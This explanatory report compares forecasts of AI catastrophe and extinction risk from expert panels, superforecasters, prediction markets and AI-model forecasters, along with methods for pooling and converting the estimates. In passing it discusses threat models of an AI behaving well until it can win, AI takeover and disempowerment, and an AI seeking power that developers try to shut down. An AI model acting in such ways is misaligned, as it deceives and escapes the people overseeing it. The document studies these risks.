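Between 2022 and 2026, the AI experts' median estimate for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' rose from 2.13% to 2.4%. The experts' median was between five and six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice as high in 2026. Almost all of this change came from the drop in the experts' median.

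The 2022 group was small and drew heavily on effective altruism, while the 2026 panel is much larger and made up of different people, so the difference between their forecasts doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried. People who thought the earlier experts were unrepresentative will see the difference as some support for their view. The wording also changed. The 2026 panel was asked about catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, which some panelists will have read more narrowly.

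The change in the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is more informative. It rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though almost four of the eight years covered by the 2022 forecast had passed without a catastrophe, so the implied yearly risk for the remaining time rose almost twentyfold. The two groups of superforecasters were not identical either, but it seems likely that forecasters with strong track records have become much more concerned about the next few years and hardly more concerned about the century.

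#### Slow and rapid progress

The experts' overall estimates lie between those for slow and rapid progress, as they should. If those were the only two possibilities, we could work out how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. For 2100, the overall estimate of 5% is three eighths of the way from 2% to 10%, which implies a 38% chance of rapid progress. The 2050 figures imply 25%, and those for 2030 imply 24%. A single person would have to use the same chance each time, because all three pairs of forecasts depend on what happens to AI by 2030. The results may differ because the medians belong to different people, and because AI progress could turn out to be somewhere between slow and rapid.

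The panel had earlier tried to estimate how likely its scenarios were, using a question similar to reciprocal scoring. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A critic pointed out that the answers are not probabilities. Someone who answers 30% for rapid progress may think there is a 30% chance that everyone will agree it was rapid, or may be sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid.

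Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. In their written reasons, they disagreed about whether the harm would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. Those who described how so many people could die mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI helped to escalate, and an AI system turning on people by itself. One panellist thought that deaths on this scale would most plausibly result from human decisions, with AI playing a secondary role.

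The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, so AI accounted for about half of that risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share separately for each expert, the median was about 30% if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid.

#### A panel of AI models

On 10 September 2026 the institute asked four leading AI models much the same questions. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the human experts' figures. For 2050, the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

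The Forecasting Research Institute publishes these forecasts because the best models now come close to superforecasters on questions that have resolved, and because a model can answer any number of questions. But the models' training text probably included many of the human estimates described so far, so we should be careful about treating their 12.3% as independent evidence, even if its closeness to the 2022 experts' 12% is a coincidence.

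#### A smaller disaster

Wave 9 also covered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The public gave it only 35%.

Superforecasters are more pessimistic than experts about the smaller event, so a general belief that AI is harmless cannot explain their low estimates of catastrophe. They doubt that the harm will grow to that size. They consider the smaller event about 80 times as likely as a catastrophe by 2050, compared with 31 times for the experts. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Few of these would naturally lead to the deaths of 800 million people.

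Both groups thought that if such an event happens, it has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying these by the overall estimates gives roughly a 16% to 18% chance by 2031 and a 31% to 35% chance by 2035.

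## Testing forecasts on smaller and nearer events

The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists can check their forecast of a smaller AI disaster long before 2100. If the outcome ought to change their estimates of AI extinction risk, they will have learned something about a question that nobody can check directly. It is hard to find events that resolve soon, have uncertain outcomes and provide real evidence about whether AI will eventually kill everyone.

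### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, for about an hour each about what would change their minds. Interviewees first gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They then named an event that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change this probability substantially, and gave the new probability. They repeated this for later events, usually covering three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The answers form a conditional tree that splits at each event into a future where it happens and one where it does not, and each branch ends in its own probability of extinction.

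The team turned these ideas into 75 questions with written criteria. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the extinction risk below 1%, spent about a minute on each. Their answers helped the researchers choose a shortlist, and the superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven worried experts each answered three or six of the shortlisted questions, chosen at random.

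#### One update, with numbers

The worried experts put AI extinction by 2100 at 16.8% on average. Take a researcher who starts there and imagines 1,000 possible futures, 168 of which end in extinction. One of the study's questions is whether AI systems will, by 2030, shut large numbers of people in some country out of voting, travel, the internet or their own bank accounts. She expects this to happen in 38% of the extinction futures, which is 64 of them, and in 16% of the other 832, which is 133. If it does happen, she must be in one of those 197 futures, and her probability of extinction becomes

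64 / (64 + 133) = 32%

If 2030 ends without it, 104 extinction futures remain out of 803, and her probability falls to 13%. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is

P(*U* | *C*) = P(*C* | *U*) × P(*U*) / P(*C*)

where *U* is extinction and *C* is the nearer event. The 38% and 16% are invented, but they roughly reproduce the experts' average answer, which was that a "yes" would multiply their estimate by 1.9.

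To measure how informative a question is, the researchers compared a forecaster's uncertainty before the answer with the uncertainty she expects to have afterwards. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is zero when she is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. Our researcher starts at 0.653 bits. A "yes" would take her to 0.909, because 32% is closer to an even chance than 16.8% is, and a "no" would take her to 0.557. She gives "yes" a 19.7% chance, so she expects to end up at

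0.197 × 0.909 + 0.803 × 0.557 = 0.626 bits

The answer would therefore remove about 4% of her uncertainty. If she thought the event had only a 1% chance, but would still raise her estimate to 32% after seeing it, the answer would remove less than 0.2%, so a dramatic event is a poor test when it almost certainly won't happen.

#### The questions that ranked highest

These were the five most informative questions for the superforecasters. The last two columns show how many times higher each group's estimate of extinction risk would be if the answer were "yes".

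| Question | Due by | Uncertainty resolved (superforecasters) | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% | 23.2 | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel or their money | 2030 | 3.55% | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Deep learning revenue | 2030 | 1.68% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
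| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 1.9 | 0.8 |

For comparison, the team picked ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. The most informative of these, about success in aligning superhuman AI, resolved only 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and nine of the 13 interview questions did better. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. People mostly write questions for forecasting sites because they care about the answers, so we shouldn't expect a question written for that reason to be informative about a different one.

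Even the interview questions would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Knowing the answers to the three in the table due by 2030 would resolve 6.6% of it, if their contributions simply added up. The superforecasters started from an average of 0.25%, so a 13.4-fold increase would take them to about 3.4%, a fifth of the experts' starting point. A consistent forecaster whose estimate would rise 13.4-fold if the event happened can give the event at most a 7.5% chance, so she should expect the answer to be "no". If she gave it a higher chance, her probability that the event and extinction both happen would exceed her total probability of extinction.

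The rankings are fragile because only four to six experts answered each question. The question about shutting people out scored high partly because one person had a strong opinion. As a check, the researchers had randomly picked a question about AI systems making purchases by themselves from the bottom half of the first round. The experts ranked it second among the questions due by 2030, so the first round was evidently a poor filter.

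More fundamentally, the scores measure only what forecasters say would persuade them. They may react differently when the event happens, and the team suggests checking this as the answers become known in 2030. But even if every forecaster updates as they said they would, they could all be wrong about what the event implies for extinction risk. Someone who believed that high AI revenue doubled the risk of extinction would find revenue figures very informative even if that belief were false.

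### From small harms to large ones

Another way to estimate extinction risk is to extrapolate from the frequency of smaller disasters. In many fields, small disasters are common and large ones rare, and their sizes roughly follow a power law, in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor always divides the frequency by another fixed factor. One Manifold user cites plagues, wars and financial crises as examples, and suggests starting from a similar curve for deaths caused by AI. He opened markets on AI disasters short of extinction so that traders could estimate the curve's shape. Traders who buy YES on these smaller disasters have a good chance of surviving to collect their winnings, so the prices should reflect their beliefs better than a price on extinction would.

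The number of events per decade that kill at least *x* people is then

*N*(*x*) = *N*(10) × (*x*/10)^(−*α*)

where *N*(10) is the number that kill at least ten, and a smaller *α* means that large disasters are less rare. Suppose that over some decade AI causes ten incidents with at least ten deaths, and one of those kills at least 1,000. A hundredfold increase in size makes incidents ten times rarer, so *α* is 0.5. If two of the ten had killed at least 1,000, *α* would be 0.35. The two records lead to very different predictions for the following decades:

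| Deaths, at least | Expected events per decade, if one incident killed 1,000 | Expected events per decade, if two did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 800 million | 0.0011 | 0.017 |

Counting one more incident raises the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1.7% per decade. The estimate could therefore depend on whether investigators blamed the autopilot or the pilot for a single plane crash.

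#### Why the largest disasters may not fit the curve

A power law has no upper limit, so with *α* at 0.5 the formula gives a small chance of a disaster that kills 80 billion people, ten times as many as are alive. The curve must therefore bend somewhere, but the data on small incidents don't show where. It might drop steeply after a few million deaths because governments step in, or flatten out near the total population because a disaster that killed 95% of people could leave the rest unable to survive.

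Large disasters may also have different causes from small ones. A car that fails to see a cyclist and a hospital program that recommends the wrong dose are dangerous because they are not capable enough. The people most worried about extinction fear an extremely capable system that works against us. Such a system would have reason to behave well until it could win, so there might be no medium-sized disasters to warn us. The Manifold user describes this view as a curve with an extreme spike, where a few people die in self-driving cars, some lose money to hackers, and a few years later everyone dies at once. He doubts that anyone has enough information to move that far from the usual curve. But wars and plagues have had much the same causes for centuries, while AI systems change every few months, so even a long record of incidents would mostly describe systems that no longer exist.

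Small disasters could also make large ones less likely. If a thousand deaths led governments to ban the most dangerous systems, a safer decade might follow one with many small disasters. Extrapolating from those disasters would then raise our estimate of the risk while the actual risk was falling.

The upper part of the curve also depends on which disasters count. The Manifold user considers synthetic plagues a massive risk, but has not fully decided whether he would count one that began when a laboratory used AI to design a virus that escaped and killed ten million people. He would be less inclined to count it if staff had made an obvious blunder or the laboratory had a poor safety record, and more inclined if the AI's contribution explained how infectious and deadly the virus was. A trader betting on deaths from AI has to guess how he would weigh these factors.

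### Betting on what experts will say

A market can also pay out based on later opinions about AI extinction risk. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI will* (2024), traders bet on whether the median answer in the next AI Impacts survey would exceed 5%. Traders expect to be alive when the survey comes out, so buyers of YES can collect if they are right, and nobody has to wait until 2100.

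The price was 69% in a copy from May 2026, with 49 traders. Much of the trading was about which survey counted. One bot had bet on NO at 80%, on the grounds that AI Impacts had already run its next survey in 2023, with a median of exactly 5%, and that researchers tend to fall back on 5% as a round number for a small risk. Bots later bought NO at 56%. In March the creator ruled that the December 2024 survey would decide the question. AI Impacts had collected those answers over a year earlier but had not yet published them.

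Suppose that a reader trusts the surveyed researchers completely and would adopt whatever median they gave. She reads the 69% as the chance of a median of 10%, and the other 31% as the chance that it stays at 5%. Her own estimate should already be

0.69 × 10% + 0.31 × 5% = 8.5%

Someone who trusts the experts would be inconsistent if she stayed at 5% while expecting to raise her estimate when the results came out. A market on the experts' opinion can therefore give her an early view of their answer.

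A market on what researchers will say in a survey can test how well traders predict the answers, but not whether the answers deserve trust, because we cannot check them against extinction itself. If researchers' estimates were ten times too high, the forecasts of traders who predicted them perfectly would be ten times too high as well. Adding a second market on the first one's price next year would not help. It would resolve sooner still, but would only predict what traders thought about what researchers thought. As with reciprocal scoring, such bets reward people for knowing the truth only if the group they are predicting is likely to find it.

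Some later opinions are better evidence than others. Researchers in 2040 will have seen 14 more years of AI development, so a forecast of their median risk estimate would at least reflect what they are likely to learn. The Manifold question about what experts in 2100 will consider the correct risk estimate for 2023 looks much further ahead, but those experts will exist only if humanity survives. If people who survive a danger tend to conclude that it was small, the market price will be too low even if traders predict the experts' views perfectly.

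### AI models that forecast a ladder of harms

The four AI models that forecast catastrophe alongside the human panel also forecast smaller harms. These forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which covers events ranging from costly incidents to the death of a tenth of humanity. The institute runs the forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO's dashboard shows the four forecasts and their median.

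The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the models by taking the highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and keeping one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Models from the same company probably share much of their training, so agreement among these four is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated forecasters.

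Harford, writing for publication on 23 September, gave AIRO's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, although it had been 6% on 10 September. A weekly update may explain the difference. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so a change in one model's forecast can move it a lot. On 10 September, Opus 5 was at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%, so the other two averaged 6%. If both were at 6% and GPT-6 Astra had then dropped to 2%, the median would have fallen to 4%.

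Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses, because we can observe them and they may provide evidence about larger ones. AIRO covers cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. But an incident can reach the lower steps of the ladder through deaths, illness or economic damage, with 100,000 deaths treated as equivalent to $220 billion. A computer failure that halted trade for a month could reach the 100,000-death level without killing anyone. A run of such failures would test the models' forecasts of expensive accidents, but would provide little evidence about whether AI could kill 800 million people.

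The models also forecast how quickly AI will improve. In September their median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch index on 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score that it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded, the forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the score is that high in March, we can run an unusually quick test by checking whether the models raise their catastrophe forecasts by about two fifths, though other news in the meantime could also change them. The test would show whether the models can predict their own updates, but not whether 0.67% is right.

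AIRO also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%, but a year without one would be nearly as likely if the chance were 1%.

### How well AI models forecast

The reason to take AIRO seriously is the models' record on other forecasts. In July 2026 an AI model reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting benchmark, meaning that the difference between their scores was too small to distinguish from chance.

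Other comparisons favour people. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews 11 analyses by Metaculus, which gave bots and its professional forecasters the same questions in four quarterly tournaments. The professionals won by a large margin each time, and in May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot. However, Metaculus's running comparison covers general models as their developers release them. Specialist companies put such a model inside a program that guides it through a long routine of searches and checks. Metaculus found that this improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Using that figure, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated the best AI forecasters' score in July at about 31, compared with 36 for the top professionals.

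Such programs can also enter the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI forecaster from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. But luck matters a great deal with fifty questions, and Preseen's forecaster had fallen to 40th at one point in the summer.

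One founder says that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if that is accurate, it may reflect speed more than judgement. An AI forecaster can search hundreds of markets for mistaken prices in the time a person takes to study one, and the founder said that his had already taken most of the easy profits. But thoroughness does help in forecasting. For one question about the Ethiopian election, Preseen's system worked through official results in Amharic.

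These results are good evidence about forecasts of elections, prices and wars over the next few months. Narayanan advises the institute's human panel and generally favours quantified forecasts, but he and Kapoor objected on Normal Tech that estimates of AI extinction risk are not "the result of a validated model or method". Success on ForecastBench validates the models only for the kinds of question the benchmark contains.

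### Distant, rare and conditional events

One distant question, from Astral Codex Ten, was whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's AI forecaster answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Preseen's AI forecaster answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%. Their agreement suggests that an AI might be able to replace a superforecaster, but it does not show that any of them can forecast accurately 14 years ahead, because all three may have made the same mistake.

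Ideally, researchers would test long-range forecasts by training a model only on text from before, for example, 1990, asking it about 2015 and scoring the answers immediately. Any later text in the training data would spoil the test, and there is far less text from before 1990 to train on. Even a good score would mostly show skill at forecasting ordinary change over 25 years, because nothing on the scale of human extinction happened in that period.

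AIRO and conditional trees both depend on conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on such forecasts about a year ago, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and sometimes seemed to misunderstand the task. Newer models are probably better, but researchers in the field still thought in 2026 that top superforecasters were ahead. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Its researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows, whereas they can't replay the history of AI with stricter laws.

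These forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. By September OpenAI was claiming a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One such surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but the repeated errors may all come from a habit of starting from past rates of change. If so, the models' estimates of extinction risk could be too low as well. Telling a model to assume that AI will advance quickly apparently doesn't fix this, because the model raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow from faster progress.

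The models may have been trained on human estimates, and they can find more through AIRO's web searches. The models do not simply copy the latest panel, since their forecast for 2050 was 6% and the human experts' was 2%. But a model could reach 6% by averaging the panel's figure with higher ones from AI company executives, and its explanation might still read like independent reasoning. Researchers could test for this by changing the estimates in a model's search results and leaving the other evidence the same. If replacing every 2% with 20% raised the forecast several-fold, the model would be relying heavily on other people's numbers.

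## Putting the estimates on a common footing

When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, it showed how much forecasts vary by contrasting two that were for different outcomes. One was Amodei's 25%, which the institute described as the chance of human extinction within a few decades but which, in Axios's account, was the chance of things going "really, really badly". The other was the 2% chance that the institute's own expert panel gave to an AI catastrophe by 2050, meaning the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Neither is an estimate of extinction, so the real disagreement could be larger or smaller than the twelvefold gap between the numbers.

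The table below gives the latest estimate from each source that has produced one. It includes one source not yet discussed. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people working on existential risk who completed a questionnaire before an invitation-only summit in February 2026.

| Source | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Date | Respondents | Pooling rule | Reward for accuracy |
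|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 14% | AI wipes out humanity | Before 2100 | June 2026 | 814 traders | Market price | Play money, for survivors |
| Metaculus, direct question | 1% | Extinction from any cause | Before 2100 | October 2025 | About 1,800 | Weighted median | Points, for survivors |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök series | 1.8% | AI cuts the population by 95% | Catastrophe by 2100 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 413 and 468 on two of the three questions | Product of three weighted medians | Points, for survivors |
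| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None, or 100 years | December 2024 | 1,489 | Median | None |
| AI safety leaders | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | February 2026 | 59 | Median | None |
| 2026 panel, experts | 5% | AI catastrophe | By 2100 | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 | Median | A record on nearer questions |
| 2026 panel, superforecasters | 2.4% | AI catastrophe | By 2100 | May–June 2026 | About 60 | Median | A record on nearer questions |
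| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 3% | AI extinction | By 2100 | October 2022 | 29 | Median | Money for predicting others' forecasts |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.38% | AI extinction | By 2100 | October 2022 | 88 | Median | Money for predicting others' forecasts |
| AIRO | 12.3% | AI catastrophe | By 2100 | September 2026 | 4 AI models | Median | None |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | September 2026 | 1 | None | None |

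This comparison excludes bets and bond yields because they only put limits on what people believe. It also excludes opinion polls because they measure how many people are worried. In The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), for example, roughly two thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The 2022 tournament is the only source in the table that asked the same people about both AI catastrophe and AI extinction by 2100. Its medians make extinction a quarter as likely as catastrophe for the experts (3% against 12%) and 18% as likely for the superforecasters (0.38% against 2.13%). Applying each ratio to the same kind of forecaster on the 2026 panel gives a rough probability of AI extinction by 2100:

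Experts: 5% × 3/12 = 1.3%

Superforecasters: 2.4% × 0.38/2.13 = 0.4%

Nobody on the panel gave these figures. The calculation assumes that the 2026 experts would use the same ratio as a much smaller group of other people did four years earlier, and that dividing one median by another shows what individuals think. It also assumes that the panel's phrase "directly caused by AI" covers the same disasters as the tournament's looser test.

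An extinction estimate derived from a forecast of catastrophe depends most on how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction. Metaculus users gave a 22% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would cut the population by 95%, and a 22% chance that a collapse of that size would end in extinction. Multiplying the two makes extinction about 5% as likely as catastrophe, so the experts' 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a 0.2% chance of extinction. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI which kills more than a twentieth of humanity will usually kill everyone, which would put the chance of extinction above 2.5%. The same forecast of catastrophe can therefore imply extinction risks that differ more than tenfold.

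Estimates that include disempowerment need a different conversion. In the discussion below the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a commenter quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that if AI systems take over, there is about a 25% chance that they will cause literal human extinction. Another participant mostly agrees with Greenblatt and puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Together, the two figures imply about a 9% chance of a takeover in the next decade that ends in extinction. That is close to Hubinger's figure, though the 35% alone would make this participant seem far more pessimistic than Hubinger.

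Multiplying by Greenblatt's 25% reduces the researchers' 10% to 2.5% and the safety leaders' 25% to about 6%. Both may still be too high. Greenblatt allows up to 300 years after the takeover for the last human to die, so some of those extinctions would come after 2100. The safety leaders' question also did not mention AI. One of them wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

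The Metaculus question about extinction covers every cause too. In the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI, while experts put it at 6% and 3%. If Metaculus users divide the risk similarly, their 1% includes about 0.4% or 0.5% from AI. The Ragnarök series gives 0.4% after the same conversion from near-extinction to extinction, so the two Metaculus estimates now agree.

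Converting the estimates to refer to the same event moves them further apart in relative terms. The safety leaders' published 25% is about ten times the superforecasters' 2.4%, but after conversion, the safety leaders' 6% is about fifteen times the superforecasters' 0.4%. The superforecasters had been asked about a disaster that could leave up to 90% of people alive, which raised their estimate and made the disagreement look smaller.

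The same two groups can disagree by more or less depending on which event they are asked about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a ratio of almost 170 to one. When asked about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups answered 32% and 1%. The ratio fell to 32 to one, but the difference grew from 20 to 31 percentage points.

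### From one deadline to another

Hubinger's forecast covers ten years, while most of the others run to 2100. The usual way to convert between deadlines assumes that the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the probability over *T* years, the probability over *S* years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*S*/*T*)

For a 10% risk per decade, extended over the 74 years to 2100, this gives

1 − 0.9^7.4 = 54%

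The safety leaders' 25% by 2100 converts to 3.8% per decade. Hubinger would then seem much more worried than the typical safety leader, but only because the conversion spreads the risk evenly across decades.

A constant yearly risk is a poor assumption for AI. It works for car crashes because next year's roads will be much like this year's, but no existing AI system could kill everyone, so most of the danger depends on when such a system arrives. The danger may also peak when AI first overtakes people and then fall, either because the systems turn out to be safe or because people learn to control them. If three quarters of the risk before 2100 fell within Hubinger's ten years, his 10% would rise to only 13% by the end of the century.

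Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI is harmless, and a 20% chance that it is so dangerous that humanity has even odds of surviving each decade. Her risk for the first decade is 0.20 × 50%, or 10%. By 2100 it is

0.20 × (1 − 0.5^7.4) = 19.9%

This is far below 54% because extra decades add no risk in the worlds where AI is harmless. Two people who agree on 10% for the next decade can therefore differ by about 34 percentage points on the risk by 2100.

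Forecasts for several deadlines show what people themselves assume. Dividing up the medians from the 2022 tournament and from the 2026 panel, as insider.gr gives them, produces these average yearly risks:

| Period | Experts, AI catastrophe (2026) | Superforecasters, AI catastrophe (2026) | Superforecasters, AI extinction (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2030 | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.00001% |
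| 2031–2050 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.0015% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.007% |

The yearly risk of catastrophe in the 2026 forecasts is almost constant, so the formula would introduce little error there. The error would be much larger for extinction. Converting the superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100 to a 2030 figure would give 0.04%, about 400 times their actual forecast for 2030.

The flat line for the experts is a little surprising. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the same panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and if so, expects it around 2050. We might expect the yearly risk to be much lower before then than afterwards. Perhaps the experts think that weaker AI could already help people cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered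 virus. Or few of them may expect a constant risk, and the flat line may only result from taking medians.

Different deadlines explain little of the spread in the first table, because nearly every estimate there runs to about 2100. The researchers' 10% comes mainly from questions without a deadline, but in 2023 their median was the same with a 100-year limit. Mismatched deadlines are mostly a problem when comparing Hubinger's ten-year figure with one for the whole century.

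### One number from many

Five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 23%. A third method works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so that 20% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. The geometric mean of *n* odds is the *n*th root of their product:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) = 0.065

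Turned back into a probability, this is 0.065/1.065, or about 6%.

The median is little affected by jokes, typing errors or misunderstandings of the question. The person who said 90% could have said 6% without changing the median. This is also a weakness, because that person might have a good reason for saying 90%.

The mean gives that answer full weight, so that answer accounts for 18 of the 23 percentage points. Using the mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the five understands the problem but has no idea which. But a few people who answer 90% for effect can dominate the mean of a large group, while people who answer close to zero can barely lower it.

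The geometric mean of odds treats very low and very high answers alike, so 0.1% pulls the result down as strongly as 99.9% pulls it up. It also handles new evidence sensibly. If a discovery doubled all five people's odds, the geometric mean and the odds at the median would double too, but the odds corresponding to the mean probability would rise by only 28%.

Its weakness is that tiny probabilities have a large effect on the result. If the lowest forecaster changed her answer from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the result would fall from 6% to 1.6%, though few people can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection. A single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero, whatever the other answers are. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave exactly zero for AI extinction by 2100, so anyone applying this method to their forecasts must first decide how to handle those zeros.

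Some forecasters use the geometric mean of odds anyway. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, pooled three of its members' probabilities for a danger it called "unintentional biochem": 10%, 2% and 0.8%. It published an aggregate of 2.6%, which matches the result of that method. The arithmetic mean would have been 4.3% and the median 2%.

All the groups in the first table except Manifold's traders report some kind of median, so the pooling rule cannot explain why their estimates differ. The pooling rule explains more of the confusion in the press. The safety leaders' mean was 34% and their median was 25%, and the AI researchers' means are also well above their medians. Comparing one group's mean with another group's median can therefore suggest a large disagreement where none exists, or hide a real one.

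### Who was asked

The tournament's organisers asked the public as well as specialists how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2% among the public, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The event, deadline and method of combining answers were the same for all three groups, so the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters must come mostly from differences between the people in those groups.

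One explanation is that people who already fear AI choose to work on AI safety, and organisers then recruit them as experts. The safety leaders are the clearest case. One critic of their survey complained that the summit had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser conceded that the group was selected for its views but doubted that the summit's reading list had much effect on the answers, since many people had probably replied before reading it. Selection may even have lowered the median, because the groups that another critic listed as missing included PauseAI campaigners and researchers around Yudkowsky, who tend to be more worried still.

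Changes in the expert panels allow a rough estimate of the effect of selection. In 2022, the experts' figure for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters', but on the more widely recruited 2026 panel it was only 2.1 times. If recruitment explains the whole fall, selection inflated the 2022 gap by a factor of about 2.7. The true factor is probably smaller, because the wording also changed and the experts had four more years of evidence.

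Selection does not show that the worried people are wrong. Someone might take up AI safety because she studied the arguments and found them convincing. We would see the same high estimates whether the arguments were good or merely persuasive to a certain kind of person.

The rival explanation, that superforecasters give low estimates because they know too little about AI, is less convincing now than it was in 2022. It had some merit then, because many of them doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median superforecaster on the 2026 panel expects it around 2047, three years before the median expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also found few differences between the two groups' forecasts of AI progress, and no systematic ones between professions. Yet the superforecasters still put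 the risk of catastrophe at half the experts' level. According to insider.gr, both groups roughly doubled their estimates when the institute told them to assume rapid progress, so the ratio between them stayed about the same.

Results from other groups give the same impression. The public knows less about AI than superforecasters do and gave a much higher estimate, though its answers depend heavily on the format of the question. Among the safety leaders, those who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in their answers. Ignorance of how fast AI is advancing may once have explained much of the gap between groups, but the gap now seems to come from different expectations of what advanced AI will do.

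### Disagreement within each group

The groups' medians differ much less than their members' individual estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding zeros. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculates that the middle 90% of non-zero answers from all experts and superforecasters ran from about one in a million to 37%.

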